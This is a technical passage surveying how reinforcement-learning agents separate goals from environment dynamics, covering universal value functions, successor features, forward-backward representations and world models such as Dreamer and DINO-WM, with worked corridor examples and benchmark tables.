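The agent's behavior when the goal is set to 3 depends on how the goal is encoded. If the input is the cell's number, 3 lies between goals the network was trained on, and a network whose output varies smoothly will probably interpolate. From cell 1, the average of the values for goals 2 and 4 is 0.905, close to the correct 0.9, so the agent is likely to walk the right way.

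Now suppose the input consists of five switches, one for each cell, and the two streams share no layers. The third switch was never on during training, so its connections still have their random starting weights. The agent's behaviour for goal 3 is therefore arbitrary, even though it has crossed cell 3 many times on its way elsewhere.

A planner with the corridor's transition table would find cell 3 under either scheme, because the table shows which moves lead there. The UVFA depends on similar numbers standing for nearby cells. If the numbers were assigned at random, the same interpolation would often give the wrong direction. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) states more generally that this kind of generalization relies on the network's ability to interpolate between task descriptions.

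Adding a wall between cells 3 and 4 of the corridor changes two entries in the transition table, "right" from cell 3 and "left" from cell 4. But it changes 12 of the 20 values above to zero, spread over all five goals. An agent that stores only values has to correct all 12, or rely on the network to generalize from some corrections to the rest.

Di Ventura and colleagues call such methods *direct* because the network maps a state, action and objective straight to a value, without separate parts for the policy, the states it will visit and the reward. They point out that a direct method cannot learn without some reward function. A transition model can be trained without one. A full set of accurate values contains information about the dynamics (in the table, a value of 1 marks neighbouring cells), but the agent has no separate model to consult about a new goal.

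Direct methods can accept more than goal states. Functional Reward Encoding, which Di Ventura and colleagues describe, uses an encoder to summarize a set of states and their rewards for the value network. This lets users specify a wider range of objectives, but the network still has to generalize from the reward functions it trained on.

### Distant goals and unfamiliar combinations

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data, without further practice. It includes mazes, robot-arm tasks and a drawing game. Some of its datasets contain only walks of at most four maze cells, while the test goals are much further away. The agent has to join up to eight of these walks together, which researchers call *stitching*. This separates knowing places from finding a route between them, since the agent may know both the starting place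 and the destination without having seen a journey from one to the other.

The table gives success rates for a simulated four-legged robot. The imitation method copies the actions that led to each state in the data. The contrastive method is the one described above. The hierarchical method picks an intermediate goal and heads for it, much as Kaelbling's method used landmarks.

| Training data | Maze | Imitation | Contrastive | Hierarchical |
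|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long walks | Medium | 29% | 95% | 96% |
| Long walks | Large | 24% | 83% | 91% |
| Long walks | Giant | 0% | 16% | 65% |
| Short walks | Medium | 45% | 53% | 94% |
| Short walks | Large | 3% | 11% | 67% |
| Short walks | Giant | 0% | 0% | 2% |

When trained on short walks, the hierarchical agent falls from 94% success in the medium maze to 2% in the giant one. The robot's body and the rules of movement are the same, and the agent can clearly still walk in the smaller mazes, so the fault is in its estimate of how to reach distant places. Short walks hurt the contrastive method more, as expected, because its estimate is based on what the recorded policies went on to do.

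Combinations of objects cause similar trouble. In one task, a robot arm presses buttons to produce a target pattern of colours, and each press changes the colour of the button and its neighbours. The best success rate was 95% on a three-by-three grid, which has 512 patterns, and 12% on a four-by-six grid, which has almost 17 million.

When Park and colleagues replaced the four-legged robot in the giant maze with a simple moving point, quasimetric reinforcement learning reached 50% with short walks, while the other five methods scored zero. This method requires its estimated distances to obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from *a* to *c* can never exceed the distance from *a* to *b* plus that from *b* to *c*. The rule gives it some knowledge of how journeys combine, which the others had to learn from data. With the four-legged robot, however, the method also scored zero.

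Later work has improved on these results by changing either the training goals or their representation. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) build on the imitation method, which is limited because ordinary relabelling takes goals only from the same episode. If the corridor data contain some walks from cell 1 to 3 and others from 3 to 5, the policy never trains on the pair "in cell 1, goal 5". Lawson and colleagues train a model to generate states that an agent could reach by switching from one recorded behaviour to another, and use those states as extra goals. Average success rose from 31% to 79% on navigation tasks, from 29% to 56% on tasks with images, and from 13% to 52% on manipulation tasks.

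The final policy still maps a state and a goal to an action, without planning. But the improvement came from a predictive model that joined separate experiences during training. This suggests that the original policies had not learned how the environment's parts connect, and that more training on individual goals would not have fixed this.

*Dual Goal Representations* (2025) learns how many steps separate pairs of states, then uses these distances to represent the goal given to the policy. Cell 3 of the corridor might become the list 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, its distance from each cell in turn. Two goals have similar representations if they are similarly easy to reach from each state, whatever their coordinates or appearance. This method outperformed earlier goal representations across 20 movement and manipulation tasks.

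*Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) is designed to reach goals outside the range of the demonstrations by learning how actions should change as the observation and the goal change. It substantially raised success on such goals in five simulated manipulation tasks and two real ones. It needs a compact description of the goal, such as a few coordinates, and does not yet work with images or language. Both methods are consistent with the corridor example, where the network generalized when the goal was given as a number but not when it was given as a set of switches.

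### Luck in the data

Goal-conditioned values are harder to learn when actions have random outcomes. Some OGBench mazes contain teleporters that send the agent to one of three exits, one of which is a dead end. A method that learns mainly from successful arrivals may overrate the teleporter. When the agent was a moving point and the training data consisted of long walks, quasimetric reinforcement learning had a success rate of 86% in the ordinary large maze but only 4% in a maze of the same size with teleporters. Its distances assume that actions have predictable results, which helps with stitching but hurts here. The contrastive method's success rate fell only from 39% to 24%, probably because it learns from the futures that actually followed each action, including those that led to the dead end.

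Return-conditioned sequence models face a more basic form of this problem. They take a desired total reward as input instead of a goal state, and learn to predict which action came next in recorded episodes that earned that total. To get good behaviour, the user asks for a high return. Suppose a button always gives a reward of 1, while a lever gives 10 one time in twenty and otherwise nothing. Every recorded episode with a return of 10 involved the lever, so a model asked for 10 will pull it and earn 0.5 on average, half of what the button gives. The model has correctly learned which action preceded high returns, but those returns came from luck, and asking for 10 does not make the lever more likely to give it. A value function avoids this mistake if it averages over all the outcomes of each action. Decision Transformer, a return-conditioned model, also did badly in the maze comparison by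 Eysenbach and colleagues. It succeeded at most 1% of the time in the four medium and large mazes, where imitation conditioned on a goal state succeeded 32% to 67% of the time. Those mazes have no random events, so luck does not explain the gap. A more likely reason is that a requested return does not specify where the agent should go.

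## Value functions split into predicted futures and reward weights

The values that a universal value function approximator (UVFA) learns mix the goal with the layout of the environment. An older idea is to keep the two separate at first. The agent predicts where a policy will take it, without reference to any reward, and then multiplies that prediction by the reward. Di Ventura and colleagues call such methods *compositional*, as opposed to direct methods such as the UVFA.

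### Counting future visits

Peter Dayan introduced the *successor representation* in 1993. For a given policy $\pi$, it stores the expected discounted number of visits that an agent starting in state $s$ will make to each state $s'$:

$$M^\pi(s,s') = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\{s_{t+1}=s'\}\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right]$$

A visit on the next step counts as 1, a visit on the step after that counts as $\gamma$, and so on. To get the value of a state, the agent multiplies each visit count by the reward for that state and adds up the results:

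$$V^\pi_r(s) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,s')\,r(s')$$

Suppose the agent in the five-cell corridor always walks right, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the episode ends when the agent enters either end cell. Its discounted visits are:

| Starting cell | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

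The table contains no goal, but the agent can use it to evaluate any reward without further experience. If cell 4 gives a reward of 2 and cell 5 a penalty of 1, the value of cell 3 is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.9 = 1.1.

However, the agent earns 1.1 only if it keeps walking right. Stepping back and forth between cells 3 and 4 would avoid the penalty and earn about 10.5. If the only reward is at cell 1, the table correctly gives a value of 0 from every starting cell, because an agent that always walks right never reaches cell 1. The table contains no better policy for that reward.

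The table also has the discount built in. If the discount is part of the objective, as White argues, a successor representation can handle only swaps that keep the discount the same.

### Successor features

A table of visits is impractical when there are very many states. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced states with features. They describe each transition by a list of numbers $\phi$ and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

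$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^\top w$$

The *successor features* $\psi^\pi$ of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\phi_1 + \gamma\,\phi_2 + \gamma^2\phi_3 + \dots\right], \qquad Q^\pi_w(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the list of features for the $k$-th transition, counting from the one that action $a$ causes.

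Barreto and colleagues give the example of a producer whose production line is stable but whose prices vary. The features are the quantities of each good, and the weights are the prices. A production policy that yields discounted totals of 30 chairs and 10 tables is worth 1,100 if chairs sell for 20 and tables for 50. If the price of a table doubles, the same policy is worth 1,600, and the producer can calculate this without running the factory.

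Successor features satisfy a Bellman equation in which the features take the place of rewards, so ordinary value-learning methods can learn them.

The assumption about the reward excludes nothing if there is only one reward, because the reward itself can serve as the feature. It matters when the designers choose the features before they know the reward. Touati and colleagues give the example of a maze where the features are the agent's coordinates, $x$ and $y$. These describe the agent's position completely, but a weighted sum of them can only reward going as far as possible in some direction, so it can't specify a goal in the middle of the maze.

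Touati and colleagues note that on a ring of $n$ cells, two features are enough to guide an agent to any goal cell, the cosine and sine of the agent's angle, though the obvious approach is to have one feature per cell. If the weights are the cosine and sine of the goal's angle, the reward is the weighted sum, which equals the cosine of the angle between the agent and the goal. This reward is highest at the goal and falls off on both sides, so an agent that maximises it takes the shorter way round.

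### Combining stored policies

Successor features make it cheap to evaluate an old policy on a new reward. To get a better policy, Barreto and colleagues store several policies with their successor features and combine them by *generalized policy improvement*. In each state, the agent considers every action followed by every stored policy, and takes the action with the highest value:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i\, Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

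If every value estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the new policy satisfies

$$Q^\pi(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

If the values are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as the best stored policy from every state, before any learning on the new task. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, value errors of 0.01 can leave its expected return at most 0.2 below that of the best stored policy.

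Suppose the corridor agent stores two policies, "always right" and "always left". A lookup table of these policies has no entry for a goal at cell 3. With successor features, the agent can still find a policy for that goal, because it can predict that walking right from cell 1 passes through cell 3. It can also do better by combining the two policies than by following either one alone. If both ends of the corridor give a reward of 1, the agent goes left from cell 2 and right from cell 4, and neither stored policy does both.

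But the method can fail when the agent needs to follow one stored policy and then switch to another. Suppose an agent on an open grid stores only "always up" and "always right", and the goal is two cells up and two cells right. The rule evaluates each first move by assuming that the agent follows a single stored policy afterwards. Both policies miss the goal after any first move, so all the values are zero and the agent's choice depends on how it breaks ties. The route up, up, right, right would earn 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the stored policies cover each half of it. A planner with a model of the grid would find this route by searching four moves ahead.

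The guarantee still holds in this case, since zero is no worse than what the stored policies achieve. Storing more policies would help. The bound Di Ventura and colleagues derive for this method includes a term that grows with the distance between the new reward weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has a policy.

### One network for many policies

Borsa and colleagues avoid a library of separate policies by training one network, called *universal successor features*, that takes a description of the policy as an input. They identify each policy by the reward weights for which it is best:

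$$\pi_w(s) = \arg\max_a \psi(s,a,w)^\top w$$

When a new reward arrives, the agent finds its weights by regression and feeds them to the network.

*Robust Successor Features* (2026) uses a more general form, with one vector $z$ for the policy and another, $w$, for the reward. The product $\psi(s,a,z)^\top w$ is the value, under reward $w$, of the policy that is best for reward $z$. Setting $z$ equal to $w$ gives the same values as a UVFA. The agent can also try several vectors $z$ and use the one that gives the highest value. *State2vec* (2019) explains that the choice of candidates moves the method between a UVFA and generalized policy improvement. A UVFA has more accurate values when its estimates are good, while improvement over known policies tends to generalize better.

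To train the network, the algorithm draws random weights $w$ and a recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$. It finds the action $a'$ with the highest current value estimate in $s'$ for those weights, then moves $\psi(s,a,w)$ towards the features of the transition plus $\gamma\,\psi(s',a',w)$. Touati and colleagues got better results by training only the product $\psi(s,a,w)^\top w$, because the policy uses nothing else. But a UVFA learns this same product. The network's output is still a prediction that is multiplied by reward weights, but this training constrains the prediction of each individual feature less.

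Someone also has to choose the features $\phi$. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that features learned with a separate objective may be hard to predict far ahead, or may omit information that a later reward depends on. TD-JEPA reduces this problem by learning the features and their predicted futures together. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) takes a simpler approach and learns features that predict the next latent state. On its own, this makes the features too similar to be useful, but adding a penalty that keeps them distinct makes the method competitive with more complex ones.

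### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, did away with hand-picked features. Their *forward-backward representation* approximates the visits themselves with two networks. The forward network $F$ summarises the future of a state and action under policy $\pi_z$, and the backward network $B$ summarises how an agent can get to a state:

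$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,ds') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(ds'), \qquad \pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

Here $M$ is the *successor measure*, which extends visit counts to continuous spaces, and $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the training data. When a reward $r$ arrives, the agent turns it into a task vector by averaging $B$ over stored states, weighted by their rewards:

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[r(s)\,B(s)\right]$$

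The agent then follows $\pi_{z_r}$. If the approximation is exact, the value of an action under this policy is the expected future visits to each state multiplied by the reward there and summed, which equals $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$. The policy always picks the action that maximises this value, so it meets the Bellman condition for an optimal policy.

Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random task vector $z$, a recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, and an unrelated state $s^+$ from the data.
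2. Find the action that $\pi_z$ would take in $s'$.
3. Adjust $F$ and $B$ so that the predicted visits to $s^+$ from $s$ match the discounted prediction from $s'$.
4. Raise the predicted visits from $s$ to $s'$, since the agent did go there.

In the version that Touati and colleagues use, steps 3 and 4 correspond to the two terms of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(F(s,a,z)^\top B(s^+) - \gamma\,\bar F(s',\pi_z(s'),z)^\top \bar B(s^+)\right)^2\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\right]$$

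The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which serve as targets. An extra term keeps the components of $B$ uncorrelated and on a fixed scale.

Task vectors can express objectives that a goal-state agent can't accept. To reach a state, the agent uses that state's $B$ vector as its task vector. To avoid other states on the way, it subtracts a multiple of their $B$ vectors. Adding the vectors of two goals sends it to the nearer one. Touati and Ollivier showed examples of this in mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. On ordinary goal-reaching, their method matched agents built for that purpose if the vectors had enough dimensions. With only 25 dimensions, the maze agent often stopped right next to its goal, because vectors with few dimensions blur the details of a reward.

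Designers can reduce the burden by giving $B$ only part of the state. In Ms. Pac-Man, $B$ received only the player's position. The agent could pursue any reward that depends only on that position, but not a goal such as getting close to a monster, because the task vector cannot represent monsters.

### Why the split is only partial

An agent using successor features stores the dynamics under a particular policy. Because a good policy depends on the reward, this only partly achieves the decoupling of dynamics from rewards that Barreto and colleagues describe.

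In the corridor, the forward-backward vectors can have one number per cell, with $z$ as the list of rewards and $F$ as the list of future visits. For a goal at cell 5, the best first move from cell 3 is right, and $F$ is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0.9). For a goal at cell 1, the best first move is left, and $F$ is (0.9, 1, 0, 0, 0). Swapping the objective changes the predicted future but not the weights of either network, so the agent can reach both goals only if the forward network has learned both futures.

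A change to the environment also alters more entries in a table of visits than in a transition model. In the table for "always right", a wall between cells 3 and 4 changes the whole rows for cells 1, 2 and 3.

Training also involves rewards, since each random vector $z$ stands for a reward and the network learns the best behaviour for it. Touati and Ollivier call this phase reward-free because the agent receives no reward and nobody specifies a family of tasks. Because of the random rewards, Di Ventura and colleagues classify universal successor features and forward-backward representations as *pseudo reward-free*. These rewards carry no information about the later task, but the network is less accurate on rewards far from those it was trained on.

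An agent can train with no rewards at all, but this leaves more work for when a reward arrives. The Proto Successor Measure expresses the visits of every policy as a weighted sum of shared functions that depend on neither the policy nor the reward. Given a reward, the agent has to search for the weights that maximize it while keeping all visit counts non-negative. According to Di Ventura and colleagues, every reward-free method that guarantees an optimal policy needs a search of this kind. An agent can skip the search only if it has already indexed its policies by the rewards they suit, which requires training on rewards.

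Forward-backward training is also circular, because the policy depends on $F$ and the correct $F$ depends on the policy. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved that the standard argument for the convergence of value learning fails here, and left open whether the method converges. In an environment with three states and three actions, the method's predictions of future visits still had an error of 0.04 after 100,000 training steps. They also proved that an exact representation needs at least as many numbers per vector as there are state-action pairs. With fewer, the value estimates for some rewards are always arbitrarily wrong. The corridor has ten such pairs, but a robot with continuous movements has infinitely many.

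The objective at least has its own route into the agent. When Jeen tested this with noisy observations, noise in the input to $B$ made the agent misidentify its task, while noise in the inputs to $F$ and the policy made it misidentify its situation. This shows that an agent of this kind can make the two errors separately. It doesn't prove that damage to one network would leave the others intact, because the networks train together.

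### Three sources of error

Di Ventura and colleagues divide the loss after a swap into three parts. For a reward $r$ and the policy $\pi$ that the agent produces for it, the bound has the form

$$\|Q^*_r - Q^\pi_r\| \le C_1\,\varepsilon_{\text{inference}} + C_2\,\varepsilon_{\text{reward}} + C_3\,\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$$

*Inference error* arises when the agent cannot compute the best policy exactly from its representation, for example because it would have to search over all policies and has stored only a few. The blind spot on the grid is entirely due to this error. *Reward error* arises when the agent's internal description of the reward differs from the real reward, as with the maze agent that can only express directions. *Approximation error* is inaccuracy in what the networks have learned, due to limited data or capacity.

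| Method | Inference error | Reward error | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features with stored policies | No stored policy suits the new reward | Reward is not a weighted sum of the features | Errors in each policy's successor features |
| Universal successor features | None | Reward is not a weighted sum of the features | Errors in generalizing across reward weights |
| Forward-backward | Vectors too short to represent all visits | None | Errors in generalizing across task vectors |
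| Direct methods | None | Different rewards share one description | Errors in the values themselves |

The zero for forward-backward representations partly reflects how errors are categorized. Touati and colleagues note that with vectors of finite length, the policies are exactly optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of the components of $B$. The resulting loss on other rewards is counted under inference error.

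For successor features, the reward error is multiplied by $2/(1-\gamma)$. At a discount of 0.95, this is 40, so a misfit of 0.01 in the reward could cause a loss of up to 0.4. These are worst cases, so Di Ventura and colleagues also computed the errors exactly in a grid of four rooms with 104 cells. Finer features eliminated the reward error of both successor-feature methods, but increased the inference error of the method with stored policies, because the same few policies had to cover more possible rewards. Universal successor features and forward-backward representations had much larger approximation errors, which grew with the length of the vectors. The total error was similar for all three methods, so the choice between them depends mostly on which type of error is acceptable.

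### Results on simulated robots

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a *behavioural foundation model* as an agent that can produce near-optimal policies for any reward in its environment with little or no extra computation. How close these policies come to optimal depends on the method and the data.

Touati and colleagues ran the first broad test, with 13 tasks in a maze and on three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a running "cheetah" and a four-legged robot. The agents learned from recorded data without rewards, and for most tasks they were then given 10,000 states labeled with rewards. Averaged over all tasks and datasets, forward-backward representations reached 81% of the score of an agent trained on each task separately from the same data. The best of ten ways of choosing features for universal successor features reached 74%, using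 features that change slowly along the paths in the data, as sine and cosine do on a ring. Other features did well on some bodies and failed on others.

Later work by Jeen showed that forward-backward agents overestimate the value of actions missing from their data, and that this gets worse as datasets get smaller or less varied. After Jeen removed every "left" move from a maze dataset, the standard agent reached neither of two goals, although the remaining data contained enough information to reach both. A version that lowers the value of actions missing from the data reached both.

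*Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025) found that learned visit counts were often enormous or negative, which real visit counts cannot be. Its method, BREEZE, keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour and uses more expressive networks. The table gives scores on the four-legged robot, with data from four exploration methods.

| Exploration method | Forward-backward | BREEZE |
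|---|---|---|
| RND | 671 | 725 |
| APS | 668 | 698 |
| PROTO | 222 | 389 |
| DIAYN | 562 | 666 |

Changing the data made more difference than changing the method. The explorers collected the data without using the reward, but how well the agent could pursue a reward still depended on what they happened to do.

In a 2026 comparison, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach tested a *one-step* method that avoids the circular dependence between policy and representation by predicting only the future visits of the policy that collected the data. Given a reward, the method picks the action that would be best if the agent followed that policy afterwards. This choice can be far from optimal. In the three-state environment, however, the method's errors fell below one in ten million within 40,000 steps, although its fixed target is also easier to learn.

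They reimplemented several earlier methods, including TD-JEPA and HILP, a direct method that represents states so that distances match the number of steps between them. The first three rows below show average returns, and the last two show success rates in per cent.

| Tasks | TD-JEPA | HILP | Forward-backward | One-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 316 | 393 | 400 | 379 |
| Cheetah | 185 | 116 | 271 | 378 |
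| Four-legged robot | 461 | 352 | 246 | 645 |
| Large maze | 14 | 34 | 25 | 30 |
| Moving a cube | 8 | 30 | 2 | 3 |

The paper gives the one-step method's average advantage over forward-backward representations as 24% in one place and as a factor of 1.4 in another. Scores are hard to compare between papers. For example, Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues report the best average score reached during training, which makes every method look better. Within this comparison, though, the one-step method did at least as well as forward-backward representations on most tasks, even though only the latter learn the best policy for every reward in theory. This suggests that forward-backward training achieves only part of what it should in theory. HILP failed 70% of the time at moving cubes, and every other method did worse.

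Researchers have also applied these methods to humanoid bodies. Meta Motivo, a model for a simulated humanoid, combines forward-backward training with imitation of recorded behaviour, which narrows the range of policies it has to learn. *P-BFM* (2026) uses a task vector to specify what the humanoid should do and a policy that senses the terrain to adjust the movements to the ground, so the same vector can produce different movements on different surfaces.

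Most of these agents still train a policy that takes the task vector as an input. *ABI* (2026) removes that policy. Like the one-step method, it predicts what follows recorded behaviour, but it does so for sequences of actions instead of single actions. Given a reward, it scores the actions that an existing policy proposes, then either picks the best or adjusts them to raise their score. The existing policy stays frozen, so the new objective affects only the scoring.

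## World models with a separate reward predictor

An agent with successor features learns where particular policies lead, so a new goal may need predictions it has never learned. A world model learns what each action does, which in principle is the same for every goal. PlaNet (2019), an early agent of this kind, planned from images using a latent dynamics model and a separate network that estimated reward. The Dreamer agents that followed kept the dynamics model and reward network separate but replaced planning with a policy trained inside the model.

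### How Dreamer works

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third generation, DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Its world model has six parts.

| Part | Notation | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ | Updates a memory of the past after each action |
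| Encoder | $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$ | Compresses the observation $x_t$ into a short code |
| Dynamics predictor | $\hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$ | Predicts that code without the observation |
| Reward predictor | $\hat r_t \sim p(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | Estimates the reward |
| Continue predictor | $\hat c_t \sim p(\hat c_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | Estimates whether the episode goes on |
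| Decoder | $\hat x_t \sim p(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | Reconstructs the observation |

The memory $h_t$ and the code $z_t$ together form the latent state. To imagine the future, the agent uses the dynamics predictor's code in place of the encoder's, so it needs no new observations. Suppose the agent in the five-cell corridor stands in cell 3, sees a picture of its position, and has its goal at cell 5. If it imagines a step right, the model produces the latent state for cell 4 and predicts a reward of 0. After a second imagined step right, the model predicts a reward of 1 and the end of the episode.

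The agent also has an *actor*, which is its policy, and a *critic*, which is its value function. Both take the latent state as input and learn from imagined experience:

1. The algorithm picks a latent state from the agent's stored experience.
2. The actor chooses an action, the model predicts the next latent state, and this repeats up to a horizon of 16 steps.
3. The reward and continue predictors label each step.
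4. The critic learns to predict the return, using its own estimate for everything beyond the horizon.
5. The actor learns to prefer actions that lead to higher returns than the critic expected.

In the real environment, the actor chooses actions without search. The agent adds the resulting experience to its store, and all the parts keep training on it.

### How reward gets into the latent state

DreamerV3 trains the six parts of its world model together by minimising a weighted sum of three losses:

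$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid z_t,h_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid z_t,h_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid z_t,h_t)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\left(1, \mathrm{KL}\left[\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p\right]\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\left(1, \mathrm{KL}\left[q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)\right]\right)$$

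The KL divergence measures how much the encoder's distribution over codes, $q$, differs from the dynamics predictor's, $p$. Each loss leaves the side marked sg unchanged, so the dynamics loss moves the prediction towards the code, and the representation loss moves the code towards the prediction. Both losses have a floor of 1, because otherwise the encoder could make its codes perfectly predictable by leaving out all information about the observation.

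The term $-\ln p(r_t \mid z_t,h_t)$ trains the reward predictor, but it also adjusts the encoder and the sequence model so that the latent state contains information that helps predict reward. The term for $c_t$ does the same for the end of the episode, which often depends on the task. The reconstruction term and the two KL losses contain no reward.

Hafner and colleagues tested how much this matters on 14 tasks. In one version they stopped reward and value prediction from shaping the latent state, and in another they stopped reconstruction from shaping it. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction, whereas many earlier algorithms learn only from reward and value. Dreamer's latent state would probably be similar under a different reward if the agent had the same experience. In ordinary training the experience would differ, because the actor collects the data and a different reward would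 lead it to different places.

Later versions also made Dreamer less sensitive to the size of the reward. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), DreamerV2 changed the codes from continuous numbers to categories, and DreamerV3 began predicting rewards and values on a compressed scale:

$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$$

On this scale, a reward of 1 becomes 0.69 and a reward of 1,000 becomes 6.9, so a new objective with much larger rewards doesn't require new training settings.

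### What has to change with the reward

| Part | After a change of reward |
|---|---|
| Encoder, sequence model, dynamics predictor, decoder | Can stay |
| Reward predictor | Needs replacing |
| Continue predictor | Needs replacing if the new task ends in different states |
| Critic | Needs retraining, because its values are for the old reward |
| Actor | Needs retraining, because its actions are for the old reward |

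Replacing the reward predictor alone would have no immediate effect on behaviour. If the corridor's goal moves to cell 1, an agent with a perfect new reward predictor still walks right, because the actor doesn't use the reward predictor when it acts. The actor changes only after more training in imagination.

The dynamics can also have gaps that reflect the old task. If every training episode ended at cell 5, the data contain no example of a leftward step from cell 5. If the new task started there, the model's prediction for that step would be a guess.

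The usual way to get a new reward predictor is *replay relabelling*. The algorithm calculates the new reward for each step of stored experience and trains a predictor on the results. This needs no further interaction with the environment, but the stored experience has to include some states that the new reward favours.

### Exploring before the task is known

Plan2Explore, by Sekar and colleagues, was an early demonstration that an agent can keep its world model while its other parts change. The agent explores without a task, so it needs a reward that doesn't depend on one. Five small networks each predict the encoding of the next image from the current latent state and action. The reward is the variance among their predictions, which is higher where the agent has little data.

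An actor and critic learn in imagination to reach states where disagreement among the five networks' predictions will be high. This lets the agent plan to reach novel states, while older methods measured novelty only after the agent had arrived. Disagreement also works well as a reward when outcomes are random. No network can predict a coin flip, but with enough data all five predict the same average, so the reward disappears and the agent explores elsewhere.

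When a task arrives, the agent relabels its data and retrains the parts that depend on the reward. Sekar and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated control tasks, with only images as input. Plan2Explore explored for 3.5 million steps. For comparison, Dreamer received the task's reward throughout the same number of steps, and another agent collected its data by acting at random. The highest possible score in these tasks is about 1,000.

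| Task | Plan2Explore | Random data | Dreamer with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 tasks | 564 | 342 | 695 |
| Cheetah running | 784 | 1 | 889 |
| Hopper hopping | 433 | 12 | 337 |
| Four-legged robot walking | 183 | 130 | 921 |
| Reaching a small target | 67 | 4 | 438 |

On average, Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's score, although it collected its data without being given the task. Results varied widely between tasks. It did better than Dreamer at hopping but much worse at walking on four legs. The random agent learned each task by the same procedure, so its low scores must come from its data, random movements that probably gave its model little information about running.

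A little experience with the task seems to make up for less exploration. After one million steps of exploration and 150,000 steps with rewards, Plan2Explore averaged 644 on eight of the tasks, about the same as its average of 637 on those tasks after 3.5 million steps of exploration alone. Dreamer, which received rewards for all 1.15 million steps, averaged 700.

Sekar and colleagues also tested whether data from one task can support another. They took the data Dreamer had collected while learning to make the cheetah run forward and used it for three new tasks: running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. It worked about as badly as data from random exploration, even for running backward. Plan2Explore did well on all three. The laws of motion were the same for every task and both agents had a separate reward predictor, so the difference came from the movements each agent's data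 covered.

### Steering by a picture or a sentence

A designer can also leave reward out of the world model entirely. *DINO-WM* starts from DINOv2, an existing image encoder, and keeps it frozen. A transition network learns from recorded data to predict how the encoding changes after each action. The planner then searches for the actions that bring the predicted final encoding $\hat z_T$ closest to the encoding of a goal image, $z_g$:

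$$\mathcal{C} = \|\hat z_T - z_g\|^2$$

Changing the goal image changes the objective, with no critic or actor to retrain. But the encoder limits which goals the agent can tell apart. When the researchers represented each image by a single vector instead of a grid of patches, success on a task of pushing an object into position fell from 90% to 44%. They suspect that the single vector loses information about where things are.

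The researchers also trained three other agents, DreamerV3, IRIS and TD-MPC2, on the same data without rewards and used them to plan towards goal images. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Model | Maze | Wall | Reaching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 98 | 96 | 92 | 90 |
| DreamerV3 without reward | 100 | 100 | 64 | 30 |
| IRIS without reward | 74 | 4 | 18 | 32 |
| TD-MPC2 without reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

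TD-MPC2 has no decoder and relies on reward to shape its latent state, so without reward it learned nothing useful for these tasks. DreamerV3 still had its reconstruction loss and did as well as DINO-WM on the two easier tasks. This agrees with the experiment in which DreamerV3 depended mostly on reconstruction. Two agents with separate reward predictors can therefore differ greatly in how much their models depend on reward. IRIS also learns to reconstruct images but did much worse than DreamerV3 on three of the four tasks, so reconstruction alone does not guarantee a useful model.

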